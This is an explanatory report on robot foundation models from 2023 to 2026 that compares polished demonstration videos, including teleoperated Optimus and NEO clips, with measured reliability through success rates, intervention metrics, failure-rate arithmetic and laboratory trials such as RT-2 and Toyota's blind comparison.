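# Robot foundation models from 2023 to 2026: demonstrations compared with reliable deployment

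## What robot foundation models are and how their reliability is measured

A robot foundation model is a large neural network that developers train on a broad body of data and then use, with or without further training, to control robots on many tasks. The data can include images and text from the web, recordings of robots at work and videos of people doing chores. Most factory robots instead follow a fixed script or a human operator's commands, according to *Where Autonomy Works* (Rivière and Denain, 2026), a survey for the research group Epoch AI. Robot-learning researchers used to train a separate network for each robot, task and place, and they had far less data than the developers of language models, according to *Vision-Language-Action Models* (Kadam and Parsa, 2026).

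Since 2023, developers of foundation models have shown robots folding laundry, cleaning kitchens and sorting parcels. These tasks all involve manipulation, which means grasping, moving and changing objects. Rivière and Denain caution that a task can look solved in a demonstration and still prove brittle in everyday use. This gap matters for judging how soon AI will have dependable physical agency, meaning the ability to do ordinary physical work in varied places, at a known low failure rate, without people standing by. That judgment requires a rough understanding of how the models work and a more exact understanding of what the published numbers measure.

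### From images to movements

The most common design is the vision-language-action model, or VLA. Developers start with a vision-language model, which takes in images and text and produces text, and adapt it to produce movement commands as well. The inputs are the current images from the robot's cameras, an instruction such as "clean up the kitchen", and the robot's own state, mainly its joint positions. The output is a short sequence of movements called an action chunk. The robot carries out some or all of the chunk, the cameras supply new images, and the cycle repeats until the task ends or someone stops the robot. A policy is the trained network that chooses the robot's next movements.

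*RoboQuest* (2026), a study of robots that search and inspect simulated rooms, describes the inputs and outputs of π0.5, a VLA from the company Physical Intelligence. At each step, π0.5 receives three camera views of 224 by 224 pixels, the robot's state and the instruction. It outputs a chunk of 20 actions, enough for one second of movement. Each action is a list of 12 numbers: six move and turn the hand, one controls the gripper, three set the speed of the mobile base and two position the torso. A five-minute chore therefore takes about 300 chunks.

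*RT-2* (Brohan, Brown and colleagues, 2023) coined the term VLA and presented the first one, which produced one action at a time and wrote it as text. The developers divided the range of each movement into 256 equal bins, so that eight whole numbers could describe an action: one to signal the end of the task, three for the shift of the hand, three for its rotation and one for the gripper. Because movements had the same format as words, the developers could train the model on web questions and robot recordings together. The largest version had 55 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a network, and ran on cloud computers that sent the robot only one to three commands a second.

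Chunks help get around the slowness because one pass through the large network covers many control steps, as *Vision Language Action (VLA) Models for Unmanned Aerial Robotics and Bimanual Manipulation* (2026) explains. The robot typically executes a chunk without using new images, so if a cup slips just after the chunk begins, the remaining commands no longer fit the scene. Developers therefore often have the robot carry out only the first part of each chunk before computing another, a practice that *π0.7* (Ai, Amin and colleagues, 2026) describes. Others compute the next chunk while the current one runs, which avoids a pause between chunks but needs some care to keep the two chunks from conflicting. Figure's *Helix*, a model for humanoid robots, uses a slower network to interpret the scene and the instruction and a fast one to issue movements 200 times a second.

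Most leading models now generate their chunks by a method called flow matching, which the developers of *π0* (2024) used for chunks of 50 actions. Take a chunk *A* from a human demonstration and a chunk *ε* of random numbers of the same size. Training blends them:

*A*<sup>τ</sup> = (1 − τ)*ε* + τ*A*

Here τ runs from 0 (pure noise) to 1 (the demonstration). The network learns to output the direction from the noise to the demonstration, *A* − *ε*. In use, it starts from fresh noise and follows its predicted directions to a finished chunk. *ScaleVLA* (2026) does this in four steps. If the chunk were a single number, with noise of 0.8 and a demonstrated value of 0.2, the direction would be −0.6, and adding it to the noise would give 0.2. The method suits movement because a task often has several good solutions. For example, people reach past a cup on its left or its right, and a network that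 learned the average would drive the hand into the cup.

Most VLAs also use only current observations. Kadam and Parsa explain that long histories take a lot of computation to process and can teach a policy to rely on misleading cues. Without a history, a policy doing a chore with many stages has to infer from the current scene which stages are complete, and it may not be able to tell what is already in a closed cupboard or whether a soup has been seasoned. Some models, including π0.7, also take in past camera frames.

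### Pretraining, fine-tuning and experience

Pretraining is the broadest stage. The vision-language model inside a VLA has learned about objects and words from web data, and developers then train it on robot data. Much of that robot data comes from teleoperation, in which a person controls the robot, on site or remotely, while the system records images and movements. RT-2's recordings came from 13 robots that worked for 17 months in an office kitchen. Physical Intelligence trained π0 on about 10,000 hours of robot data, and by 2026 another model, LingBot-VLA, used about 20,000. Developers increasingly mix in video of people, data from simulated robots and recordings of robots' own attempts. Brohan and colleagues found that web data helped RT-2 apply its movements to new objects and commands, but did not give it physical skills beyond those in the robot data.

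Fine-tuning is further training on data from a particular task or site. Usually, someone teleoperates the robot through the task hundreds of times and the developers train a model on the recordings, according to a roboticist interviewed in Scientific American's *He built the ultimate test for humanoid robots, and they beat it*. The amount of data can be modest; Physical Intelligence reported collecting under nine hours per task for most of one set of difficult household tasks. Rivière and Denain observe that the best results on the harder tasks still depend on fine-tuning, and they advise against assuming that a fine-tuned skill carries over to new objects or places unless someone has shown that it does.

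Demonstrators mostly succeed, so their recordings contain few of the situations that follow a mistake, such as a half-folded shirt that has slid off the table. A policy that has learned only by imitating successes may have no useful response in those situations, and this weakness matters a good deal for reliability.

Training on the robot's own experience is meant to fill this gap. In RECAP, the method behind Physical Intelligence's π\*0.6, one network estimates how well an attempt is going, and the policy learns which actions turned out better or worse than expected. The training data combine demonstrations, the robot's unaided attempts and corrections by experts. Ai and colleagues took a simpler route with π0.7. They labelled recordings, including failures, with the time taken, a quality score from 1 to 5 and any mistakes, so that the policy could learn from poor attempts without reproducing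 them. When the robot is in use, the prompt specifies speed, high quality and no mistakes. With either method, the policy learns only during training runs, so a robot that drops a glass will keep handling glasses the same way until its developers retrain it.

### Models from RT-2 to Helix 2.5

Google DeepMind released RT-2 in July 2023. Two open models, which outside researchers could download and adapt, followed in 2024, Octo in May and OpenVLA in June. Physical Intelligence published π0 in October 2024. In March 2025, the chipmaker NVIDIA released GR00T N1, for humanoid robots, and Google DeepMind released Gemini Robotics. Kadam and Parsa list these dates. Physical Intelligence followed π0 with *π0.5* (2025) on 22 April 2025, π\*0.6 in November and π0.7 in April 2026. Figure's first Helix model dates from February 2025. eWeek's *Figure Launches Humanoid Robot Upgrade Helix 02 for Full-Body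 Autonomy* (2026) reported on Helix 02 on 13 February 2026, and the company's chief executive, Brett Adcock (2026), announced Helix 2.5 on 17 September.

Most models of 2025 and 2026 are much smaller than RT-2, which has 55 billion parameters. They have between 3 and 7 billion, and π0.7 has about 5 billion. *ScaleVLA*, from November 2026, is an exception with 552 billion, though its developers trained only the part of the network that produces the movements.

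Some recent robot foundation models are not VLAs in the strict sense. Figure pretrained one of them, Helix 2.5, from random starting values on recordings of human behaviour, whereas Helix 02 began from a vision-language model, according to *Figure租了30套房，让机器人挨家“考核家务”* (2026), from the Chinese news site 华尔街见闻. World-action models begin from networks that generate video, and they predict the coming camera frames together with the robot's actions. Google's general-purpose Gemini 4 models, introduced in October and November 2026, control robot arms by planning a task and writing code for it. The same measures of reliability apply to all of these models, because the measures concern what the robot gets done.

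### Success rates, interventions and running time

Reliability is measured in trials. A trial is one attempt at a task from a set starting state, which someone scores as a success or a failure. The success rate is the share of trials in which the robot completed the whole task. Some developers instead report partial credit, often called task progress, and the two can differ widely. A robot that clears four of five plates in every trial and drops the fifth earns 80% in partial credit but has a success rate of zero. Partial credit helps engineers find where a policy fails, but people who need the whole task done will care more about the success rate.

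A robot's success rate depends on the scoring rules as well as its performance. Under Figure's strict rules for Helix 2.5, the robot had to put away all 13 to 15 toys to pass the living-room task. Testers gave no partial credit and counted a single safety intervention by a person as a failure. A looser rule, such as allowing one toy to remain on the floor, would raise the success rate for the same robot.

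What was new to the robot also matters. Developers call a test zero-shot when they have no training data from the place, the object or the task, but the term does not specify which. Figure's tests of Helix 2.5 were zero-shot for the homes and objects, but the company had collected data on all the tasks elsewhere.

Even a strict success rate leaves out much of what happens in continuous work. Before each trial, a person usually puts the objects back, returns the robot to its starting pose and checks that everything is in order. In a laundry or a kitchen nobody does this, and each task begins wherever the last one ended. If a robot places each folded towel two centimetres too far left relative to the previous one, it can pass every trial separately, but the twentieth towel will be 40 centimetres out of place. *Habilis-β* (2026), from the South Korean company Tommoro Robotics, describes how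 starting states drift and small errors accumulate as tasks repeat, until someone has to step in. It reports that models with a high success rate in single trials could deteriorate quickly under repetition, and attributes this at least partly to training data in which every recording stops at the first success. A success rate also doesn't measure speed, and it counts a dropped sock and a broken glass as equal failures.

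For continuous work, two further measures are more informative. Throughput is the number of tasks completed per hour of running time. Mean time between interventions, or MTBI, is the running time *T* divided by the number of interventions *K*:

MTBI = *T* / *K*

An intervention occurs when a person must reset, rescue or take over the robot before work can continue. In its one-hour runs, Tommoro Robotics counted an intervention whenever the robot exceeded a time limit for the task or an operator stopped it.

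Suppose a robot folds 240 towels in an eight-hour shift and needs help 16 times. Its throughput is 30 towels an hour and its mean time between interventions (MTBI) is half an hour. Multiplying the two gives 15 towels per intervention. A slower robot that folds 80 towels in the same shift, also with 16 interventions, has the same MTBI but folds only five towels per intervention. MTBI alone makes slow robots look better than they are because they have fewer chances to fail each hour, so it is meaningful only alongside throughput.

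Mean time between interventions (MTBI) also depends on how an intervention is defined. A longer time limit gives the robot more time to free itself, which reduces the number of interventions. MTBI doesn't measure how much work each intervention takes. A remote operator may need five seconds to confirm a grasp, while an engineer may need twenty minutes to restart a jammed arm. In *Deployment intelligence for physical AI*, Ando argues for reporting the difficulty of recovery and the load on the operator as well as the frequency of interventions, because a robot with few collisions may still rely on a trained engineer to restart it repeatedly.

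### How small failure rates add up

A policy that grasps objects almost perfectly can still be poor at clearing a kitchen, because household and factory chores consist of many steps. If each step succeeds with probability *p*, and one failed step ruins the chore, then a chore of *k* steps succeeds with probability *p*<sup>*k*</sup>. At a 99% success rate per step, a robot completes a twenty-step chore about 82% of the time. At 95% per step, it completes the chore about 36% of the time. To complete it 99% of the time, the robot needs a success rate of about 99.95% per step.

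The same multiplication applies over days. A robot that does 20 chores a day and completes 99% of them fails about once every five days on average. At 99.9%, it fails about once every fifty days. The reliability needed depends on the chore and the consequences of a failure. Rivière and Denain estimate that robots that fold laundry and clean with more than 90% reliability would have a large consumer market, even at around $20,000 each. A towel that needs refolding is a small nuisance, but at 20 chores a day, 90% reliability means an average of two failures a day that someone has to notice and deal with.

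High reliability is also hard to prove. If a robot's true failure rate is *f*, the chance that it completes *n* trials without a failure is (1 − *f*)<sup>*n*</sup>. Setting that chance to 5% and solving for *f* gives the highest failure rate consistent with a failure-free record at 95% confidence. This rate is roughly 3/*n* for all but small *n*, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is very nearly −3. Under the exact formula, a robot that succeeds in ten out of ten trials could still have a true failure rate of about a quarter.

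| Success rate per chore | Failures at 20 chores a day | Trials needed, all successful, to show it with 95% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | two a day | about 30 |
| 99% | one in 5 days | about 300 |
| 99.9% | one in 50 days | about 3,000 |
| 99.99% | one in 500 days | about 30,000 |

Showing 99.9% reliability takes about 4,700 trials if one of them fails, instead of 3,000 if none do. The rule also applies to running time if interventions arrive at a steady average rate. If a robot works for eight hours without help, this shows, at the same confidence, only that its MTBI is at least about two hours and forty minutes.

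Few developers run tests on this scale for one task. At three minutes a trial, including the reset, 3,000 trials take 150 hours. The blog post *What Do Robotics Leaderboards Tell Us About The State of Robot Learning?* points out that real robots are expensive and that resetting a physical scene takes labour that testing a language model does not. Brohan and colleagues ran about 6,000 trials for *RT-2*, but spread them over several models and many conditions. A claim of 99.9% reliability usually has to rest on records from daily operation, where trials accumulate as the robots work.

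All of this arithmetic assumes that steps and trials are independent, meaning that the outcome of one does not change the odds of the next. With real robots, the outcome of one step or trial sometimes raises the odds of success on the next and sometimes lowers them.

Errors compound less when a robot can recover from them. If the robot doing the twenty-step chore detects every failed step and retries it once, with the same 95% chance of success, a step fails only when both attempts fail. Each step then succeeds 99.75% of the time, and the whole chore succeeds about 95% of the time instead of 36%. For long chores, detecting and correcting mistakes can improve reliability more than a better first attempt. The gain is smaller when both attempts fail for the same reason, such as a gripper that cannot hold a wet glass, or when the first failure makes a retry impossible, such as when the glass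 breaks.

The simple formula and the 3/*n* rule both assume independent failures, so their results can be wrong when failures are correlated. Suppose a robot averages 95% on each step because it always fails in one home in twenty, where it cannot handle the lighting, and never fails in the others. It then completes the chore in 95% of homes and never in the rest, whereas the simple formula predicts a 36% success rate. Similarly, three thousand trials without a failure on one laboratory table limit the plausible failure rate only on that table. For a claim about homes in general, *n* is closer to the number of homes tested, so 30 homes without a failure are still compatible with failures in up to about one home in ten.

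### Kinds of evidence

The public record on robot foundation models contains several kinds of evidence, each suited to a different question. Ando distinguishes capability evidence, about whether a robot can do a task, from deployment evidence, about whether people can install the robot, keep it running, rescue it and update it at a real site. No amount of capability evidence can substitute for deployment evidence. Rivière and Denain grade tasks on a similar scale, from early research through laboratory validation and pilot projects to production, where the robot has proven economic value.

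| Kind of evidence | Question it can answer |
|---|---|
| Demonstration videos | Has the robot done the task at least once? |
| Developers' own laboratory trials | How often does it succeed under conditions the developer chose? |
| Independent tests and shared benchmarks | Do the results hold up when others set the test, and how do models compare? |
| Trials in unseen homes, from which developers collected no training data | Does a skill carry over to a new place? |
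| Long runs on a single task | How fast does the robot work, and how often does it need a person? |
| Records from factories, warehouses and laundries | Does it do useful work for a customer, and with how much support? |
| Accounts of remote operators and of robots sold to households | How much of the work does a person do from a distance? |

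## Demonstration videos: what they show and what they leave out

A company video of a robot finishing a chore proves that the robot did the chore at least once. The footage usually doesn't show how many attempts the developers made, how fast the playback runs, whether they trained the robot in that room, or whether a person was controlling it. Sergey Levine, a cofounder of Physical Intelligence, which makes such videos, told Ars Technica that "there's always a gap" between a demo and a robot's real capability (*The skeptic's guide to humanoid robots going viral on the Internet*, June 2026).

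### What one successful take can establish

If a robot completes a task with probability *p*, the chance of at least one success in *n* filmed attempts is 1 − (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>. Twenty attempts produce at least one good take 88% of the time if the robot's success rate is 10%, and practically always if it is 95%. The published clip would look much the same in both cases, so viewers can learn little from it about the robot's success rate. Even if the developers had filmed a single attempt and promised to publish it whatever happened, one success would only rule out success rates below 5%, at 95% confidence.

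Playback speed is easier to check, if the company discloses it. Rivière and Denain found that developers often speed up their videos of robots tidying bedrooms, by up to ten times. In a SkildAI clip of a robot putting earphones into their case, the playback speed kept changing, so they could estimate only that the robot was at least three times slower than a person.

It is harder to tell whether a policy was trained in the room shown in the video. A policy fine-tuned on hundreds of demonstrations in one kitchen can look identical on video to one trained without any data from that kitchen. Levine gave the example of a robot pouring a glass of wine. The difficult part is pouring from any bottle into any glass in any place, and no single demonstration can cover that.

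A humanoid shape also misleads viewers about what a robot can do. Jonathan Hurst, a cofounder of the humanoid maker Agility Robotics, told Ars Technica that people who see a humanoid dance assume it can do whatever a dancing person could do, but don't assume this about a robot arm. He said many startups exploit this assumption when they raise money.

### Mobile ALOHA and Optimus

In January 2024, three Stanford researchers released videos of Mobile ALOHA, a two-armed robot on wheels that cost about $32,000 to build. In the best-known video, the robot sautéed a shrimp. In another, it did laundry, watered plants and opened a beer at the home of Zipeng Fu, one of the researchers. Fu said a person was teleoperating the robot in the home video "for now", according to The Decoder's *Watch a low-cost, all-purpose robot fry shrimp autonomously*. Stanford Engineering also acknowledged in *Meet the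 robot that learned to sauté shrimp* that some of the tasks on video "weren't autonomous".

The robot cooked the shrimp autonomously. *Mobile ALOHA* (Fu, Zhao and Finn, 2024) reports success rates of 80% to 95% on six other tasks, such as calling a lift and wiping up spilled wine, with 20 trials each. Cooking shrimp, the robot's most famous skill, had the lowest success rate, at 40% over five trials. The robot added the oil and the shrimp every time, flipped the shrimp in three trials and got it into the bowl in two. With so few trials, the true rate could lie anywhere between about 5% and 85%. The starting conditions were also easy, since the researchers varied the robot's position by no more than 5 centimetres and the positions of the objects by no more than 2.

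A robot can sometimes complete a task by replaying a recording of a person's movements without reacting to anything. Viewers could not have ruled this out from the footage, but Fu and colleagues also tested it by replaying demonstrations with every object back in its original place. The replays never completed any of the tasks, largely because the wheels did not move precisely enough, so the policy must have been correcting errors as it went. It was not a robot foundation model, though, because the researchers trained a separate policy for each task.

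Also in January 2024, Tesla's chief executive, Elon Musk, posted a clip of the company's humanoid robot, Optimus, taking a T-shirt out of a basket and folding it. A viewer pointed out a teleoperation glove at the edge of the frame, and about 20 minutes later Musk posted a clarification, according to New Atlas' *Busted*. He wrote that Optimus "cannot yet do this autonomously" but certainly would, and that it would then no longer need "a fixed table with a box that has only one shirt", as quoted in IoT World Today's *Tesla Humanoid Robot Optimus Folds Laundry in New Video*. The clip was good evidence that the robot's arms and hands could fold a shirt under human control, but it provided no evidence about whether a policy could control them to do the same.

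Tesla's Optimus robots walked among the guests, poured drinks and played rock, paper, scissors at "We, Robot", an invitation-only event on 10 October 2024. *Tesla Optimus bots were remotely operated at Cybercab event* (Los Angeles Times, 2024) reports, citing people familiar with the matter, that employees remotely oversaw many of these interactions, although the robots walked without outside control. Musk did not mention the operators in his remarks on the webcast. One of the sources said he had asked for the robots only about three weeks before the event, which left too little time to get the software ready.

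Guests at Tesla's 2024 Robotaxi event could learn that humans were assisting the Optimus robots if they asked. One robot's voice said, "I'm not yet fully autonomous", according to Fortune (2025). Six days after the event, Tesla engineer Milan Kovac confirmed that "of course they were human assisted to some extent", according to Axios' *Tesla Optimus humanoid robot needed human help at AI event* (2024). The robots walked and danced autonomously, while operators helped them serve beer and converse, according to Notebookcheck's *Tesla confirms Optimus bots at Robotaxi event were human-assisted* (2024). Tesla responded to the controversy with a video of Optimus walking around a Tesla building by itself.

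The reactions of professional investors suggest what an audience infers without such details. According to the Los Angeles Times, Wedbush analyst Dan Ives wrote that the humanoid was potentially much closer to reality than he had thought before the evening. Gene Munster of Deepwater Asset Management later said he had been "fooled", though he still saw potential in the robots.

### Helix and NEO

In a February 2025 video from Figure, two humanoid robots, both running the first Helix model, put away groceries together and passed items to each other. Figure said it had trained Helix on about 500 hours of teleoperated data and tested it only on items the robots had not handled in training. The demonstration was therefore zero-shot for the objects, but Figure did not say that the kitchen was also new to the model.

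Figure also wrote that in "systematic testing" its robots had successfully handled thousands of new items in clutter, but it didn't give the number of attempts. Two thousand successes in 2,100 attempts would suggest a robot that could handle groceries almost unsupervised, while the same number in 6,000 attempts would not.

1X launched NEO, a humanoid robot for the home, in October 2025. According to Token Runner's *Who's Holding the Controller?* (2026), the company's post of the launch video on X had reached about 69 million impressions a year later, and 1X did not state in the post's text whether the robot was acting autonomously. The technology reviewer Marques Brownlee pointed out that 1X had labelled two scenes in the video itself as autonomous, one in which NEO got the door and one in which it put away dishes. Bernt Børnich of 1X replied that every action with the AI planner's text on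 screen was "100% autonomous", and that he hoped to ship a mostly autonomous robot in 2026.

This labelling is accurate, but viewers have to notice the text in two scenes and infer that a person may be controlling the robot in the others. Rivière and Denain, for example, concluded only that 1X's demonstration of NEO watering plants "does not appear to be autonomous". When a Wall Street Journal reporter tried NEO that month, an operator in another room was controlling it.

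Figure's *Introducing Helix 02* (2026) states that all the videos were "fully autonomous, not teleoperated". In the longest, a robot unloads a dishwasher, puts the dishes in cabinets across the kitchen, reloads the machine and starts it. The run lasts four minutes and includes 61 actions, with no resets and no human intervention. When its hands are full, the robot closes a drawer with its hip. Figure did not publish the number of attempts or a success rate.

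A continuous run of this length is more informative than a clip of one grasp. If the 61 actions succeed independently and any failure ends the run, a policy needs a success rate of about 96% per action to finish one run in ten, and about 99% to finish half its runs. Figure says that the policy recovers from some errors, so the real rate per action could be lower. The video is therefore decent evidence that most individual actions work in this kitchen, but weak evidence of how often the policy completes the whole chore. Rivière and Denain noted in February 2026 that Figure had not shown its dishwasher skills in new kitchens or with small cutlery.

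Shorter clips from the same release show a robot picking a single pill out of an organiser and pushing exactly 5 millilitres from a syringe. Both are impressive for a robot hand, but nobody could responsibly use a robot for either task without knowing its error rate.

In March 2026, Figure released a video of Helix 02 tidying a living room. The robot sprays and wipes a table, collects toys, throws a pillow back onto the couch and turns a TV remote in its hand to press the right button, according to eWeek's *Figure's Humanoid Robot Picks Up Toys, Wipes Surfaces in New Demo* (2026). Figure said the model had learned the task from new data alone, with no new algorithms. The video gives some support to the claim that Figure can add skills easily, but it doesn't show how often such a skill works in other people's living rooms. Measuring that takes a trial, and in September Figure published one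 that tested Helix 2.5 in 30 unseen homes.

### How often makers state that a robot is autonomous

The AI site Token Runner published a small tally of autonomy labels on 28 October 2026, covering ten videos from six makers. The site checked whether each video or its maker's own page stated that the robot was acting by itself.

| Label | Videos | Makers |
|---|---|---|
| Autonomy stated | 3 | Figure (all three) |
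| Partly labelled | 1 | AGIBOT |
| Not stated | 5 | Boston Dynamics (three), Unitree, UBTECH |
| Not checked | 1 | 1X |

None of the ten videos came with a statement that a person was steering. The tally suggests that viewers of prominent robot videos often can't learn from the maker who is in control, but it can't be used to estimate how common this is across the industry. Token Runner gave no rule for choosing the videos. It introduced them by referring to the makers' most-watched videos, but only four of the ten had more than a million views on YouTube. Two companies account for six of the ten, so a different choice of videos could easily have changed the totals.

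The labels also do not reliably show what the robots did. The site read statements but did not check the robots' behaviour, and a missing label is not evidence of teleoperation. For example, Unitree left its October launch video unlabelled but had marked another post "Fully Autonomous" in September. The site did not check the 1X video because the video had no captions to read. If the other checks also relied on captions, they could have missed on-screen text, which 1X used to mark its autonomous scenes at the NEO launch.

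### The Robot Olympics

Some demonstrations come with a success rate. In 2025 the roboticist Benjie Holson proposed a "Robot Olympics", a set of everyday tasks that he expected current robots to fail. It had five categories, each with a bronze, a silver and a gold task. The tasks included using a key, turning a sock inside out, spreading peanut butter and washing a greasy pan. About three and a half months later, on 22 December, Physical Intelligence published videos of its robots doing many of them. The company had fine-tuned a model based on π0.6 for each task, in most cases on less than nine hours of data.

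The videos show robots completing gold-medal tasks in three categories and silver-medal tasks in the other two. The company considered the two remaining gold-medal tasks physically impossible for its robot under the rules. The robot's gripper was too wide to fit inside a shirt sleeve, and the robot could peel an orange only with a tool.

Physical Intelligence's *Moravec's Paradox and the Robot Olympics* (2025) also reports that its policies averaged a 52% success rate and 72% task progress, which gives partial credit. The company wrote that the policies were "often not consistent" and that it had not done everything possible to raise the success rate. An ordinary vision-language model, fine-tuned for comparison without the robot pretraining, never completed a task and averaged 9% task progress.

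A viewer who saw only the videos would reasonably have concluded that the robot could now unlock a lock, make a sandwich and clean a pan. The published success rate of 52% implies that an average attempt was about as likely to fail as to succeed. At that rate for each chore, a robot given five in a row would complete all five about 4% of the time.

The skills were also narrow, which the averages do not reflect. According to the newsletter Understanding AI, the developers used 176 successful examples, about eight hours of data, to train the robot to turn a sock inside out. Rivière and Denain noticed that the robot with the key turned it to the correct angle without looking at the keyhole, which suggested to them that the developers had trained it on those particular locks. That robot was also about five times slower than a person. The comparison with the ordinary vision-language model is more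 encouraging, and viewers could not have learned about it from a highlight reel. Similar fine-tuning without the pretraining produced no successes, so the pretraining contributed a great deal.

### How people interpret success rates

Publishing a success rate helps only if people can use it. Sheidlower, Huang and colleagues (2026) tested this with non-roboticists in *How Users Understand Robot Foundation Model Performance through Task Success Rates*. They recruited 112 participants online and excluded 11. Each participant judged 16 kitchen-style tasks, such as moving a bottle of tea to the refrigerator door, using real results and videos from three published robot-learning projects.

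Before each video, participants saw a request, a still image and some combination of four kinds of information: the robot's estimated success rate, its most likely way of failing, and the same two facts for a similar task. The "estimates" were the measured results. Participants rated their confidence and then watched the robot succeed or fail, an outcome drawn at random according to the measured success rate.

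Higher success rates made people more confident, as the researchers had hoped, but people did not become very good at predicting outcomes. The estimated success rate was the only information that significantly improved their predictions, and with it they were right 61.9% of the time. The average success rate over the 16 tasks was about 66%, so someone who always predicted success would have been right slightly more often. This comparison is a little unfair to the participants, because the researchers never asked them for a yes-or-no prediction and counted a neutral answer about confidence as a prediction of failure.

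The study also found signs of overconfidence. When participants gave their highest rating for confidence in the robot's success, the estimated success rate they had seen averaged only about 76%. At that rate, a robot fails about one attempt in four, so a buyer who expected it to work reliably would be disappointed within a day or two of ordinary chores.

Participants wanted to know more than the rate. A majority found descriptions of failures useful, and some asked how serious a failure would be or whether the robot could recover. Eight wanted to watch the robot attempt the task repeatedly. Sheidlower and colleagues also asked 14 people in a university lobby to watch a robot arm that regularly failed to put soup cans on a shelf. One of them worried about a can falling on a ceramic tile floor at home. A promotional video of a single success leaves out this kind of information, but the study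 did not test promotional videos, so it can't show how far they mislead people.

### The makers' reply

Robot makers can answer that a demonstration shows a task is possible, and that they never claimed it measured reliability. Their own wording often supports them. Figure called its Helix 02 results "early", and Physical Intelligence described its Olympics policies as "initial solutions". Kovac said the assisted robots at Tesla's event were there to help show a vision of the future.

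A single genuine success can also refute a claim that robot hardware cannot do a task, whatever the success rate. Holson had chosen his tasks because he thought current approaches would not work on them. He expected spreading peanut butter to require a sense of force, and handling keys or socks to require hands with many fingers. Physical Intelligence's robots did these tasks with cameras and simple two-fingered grippers, and Holson conceded he had been wrong, according to Robots and Startups' *Pi wins humanoid olympics then Figure drops new Helix 02 brain*.

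A demonstration can be defended as showing only that a task is possible, but that defence is weaker when makers attach broader claims to the same footage. Alongside the grocery video, Figure wrote that its robots could pick up "virtually any small household object" and that Helix was ready for commercial deployment because it ran on the robot's own low-power processors. At "We, Robot", Musk told the crowd that Optimus would do whatever they could think of, including babysitting. People's high expectations came partly from these claims, not only from misreading the demonstrations.

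A demonstration can still be impressive when its success rate is published. Physical Intelligence released its 52% success rate together with the videos, and Understanding AI reported that Holson still called it "wild" that a company had done almost all of his tasks within about three months.

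## Developers' own laboratory trials across many tasks

In laboratory trials, developers count failures as well as successes. They can also run several models under the same conditions to measure what pretraining adds. But developers usually design the tests themselves, and the success rates depend heavily on that design.

### What web data added to RT-2

In *How Google taught LLMs to control robots and started a robotics boom*, Lee (2026) calls RT-2 the "GPT-3 moment" of robotics. GPT-3, a language model from 2020, could do many kinds of task without special training, but developers took about five more years to build capable agents.

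Brohan and colleagues compared two versions of RT-2 with four other policies, all trained on the same robot recordings. More than 200 of the test tasks were familiar from training, such as picking up a can or opening a drawer, though the positions of the objects and the robot varied. Over 280 others involved new objects, backgrounds or surroundings, including an office desk with monitors.

RT-2 did about as well as its predecessor, RT-1, on the familiar tasks. On the unfamiliar ones, its success rate was about twice that of RT-1 and one other policy, and about six times that of the rest. RT-2 was far larger than RT-1, which had 35 million parameters, but size alone doesn't explain the difference, because a 5-billion-parameter version that the developers trained from scratch, without the web pretraining, did very poorly. Starting from a vision-language model helped a lot, and including web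 data alongside the robot data during training helped further.

The developers also gave instructions that required knowledge missing from the robot data, such as to move a can to the person with glasses or an apple to the number 3. The best version of RT-2 succeeded at these tasks more than three times as often as RT-1.

These averages are more reliable than the result for any single task. Even if all of the study's roughly 6,000 trials had gone into the main comparison, each of the six policies would have attempted each task only about twice.

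Developers mostly used later VLAs, such as OpenVLA and π0, as starting points for fine-tuning. Ai and colleagues wrote in 2026 that earlier VLAs often struggled to follow even the instructions they had been trained on unless developers fine-tuned them for the task. This raises the question of whether broad pretraining is worth the effort compared with training a network only on the task that matters.

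### Toyota's blind comparison

In *A Careful Examination of Large Behavior Models for Multitask Dexterous Manipulation*, Barreiros, Beaulieu and colleagues (2025) at the Toyota Research Institute pretrained robot foundation models on about 1,700 hours of demonstrations from public robot data and more than 500 of the institute's own tasks. They fine-tuned a pretrained model on each test task and compared it with a single-task policy of the same architecture, trained on the same demonstrations of that task without pretraining.

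The study included 1,800 trials on real robots. Each policy attempted each real task 50 times under each set of conditions, and each simulated task 200 times. The 16 familiar simulated tasks alone therefore took about 19,000 runs.

For each real trial, an evaluator arranged the objects to match a stored picture, which the software laid over the live camera view. Every policy then made one attempt, in random order, and the evaluator restored the arrangement after each. The evaluators did not know which policy was running, so their hopes for the pretrained model could not affect how they placed objects or judged doubtful grasps. The random order kept gradual changes, such as fading daylight, from favouring one policy.

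Other staff rechecked the scoring of about 27% of nearly 2,700 real attempts, some of them from earlier rounds of the study, and found a 2.3% discrepancy in success rate. That is small enough to compare policies with very different success rates, but too large to distinguish a robot that fails 1% of the time from one that fails 2%.

The researchers counted one policy as better than another only if a statistical test separated them at 95% confidence, after a correction for the number of policies compared. With 50 trials per policy and both success rates near 50%, even a simple test requires a gap of about 20 percentage points. Two policies with "no clear difference" could therefore still differ enough to matter to a user.

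The table shows on how many tasks the fine-tuned model had a clearly higher success rate than the single-task policy. In the changed conditions, the researchers deliberately made the scene differ from the training data.

| Test tasks | Conditions | Real robots | Simulation |
|---|---|---|---|
| In the pretraining data | usual | 2 of 3 | 3 of 16 |
| In the pretraining data | changed | 2 of 5 | 10 of 16 |
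| New, simple | usual | not tested | 2 of 3 |
| New, simple | changed | not tested | 3 of 3 |
| New, complex | usual | 2 of 5 | 3 of 5 |
| New, complex | changed | not tested | 1 of 5 |

When Barreiros and colleagues pooled results across tasks, the fine-tuned model performed better on both familiar and new tasks, with real and simulated robots. Its advantage on familiar simulated tasks was larger under changed conditions. This is encouraging because homes and workplaces keep changing.

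Pretraining also reduced the task data needed. The single-task policy never managed to set a breakfast table, one of the complex real tasks, even with all the demonstrations. A pretrained model fine-tuned on 15% of them did better. In simulation, the pretrained model needed less than 30% of the task data to reach similar performance.

The single-task policy clearly outperformed the fine-tuned pretrained model on one familiar simulated task in each set of conditions. Under the original conditions, the fine-tuned model turned a cup upside down in only 33.5% of runs, and in 89 of 200 runs the robot never left its starting position. This failure disappeared under the changed conditions, but there the model did worse than the single-task policy at stacking plates, and the researchers found no systematic cause. They did not correct for the number of tasks they tested, so an occasional difference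 could be due to chance, but the robot's failure to move in almost half of the cup runs is clearly a real problem.

Without fine-tuning, the pretrained model was clearly worse than the single-task policy in three of eight comparisons on real robots and not clearly different in the other five. After finishing the evaluation, the researchers found an error in how they had scaled the pretraining data, which may have lowered the pretrained model's scores.

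These results are strong evidence that pretraining followed by fine-tuning beats training on one task alone, but they do not measure how reliable either approach is. The researchers made the tasks hard, aiming for success rates near 50% so that differences would be easy to see, and they warn that a tester can easily move the absolute rates up or down. They also tested particular trained copies of each policy, so the statistics do not cover how much the results would vary if the policies were retrained.

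### How π0.7 learns from poor examples

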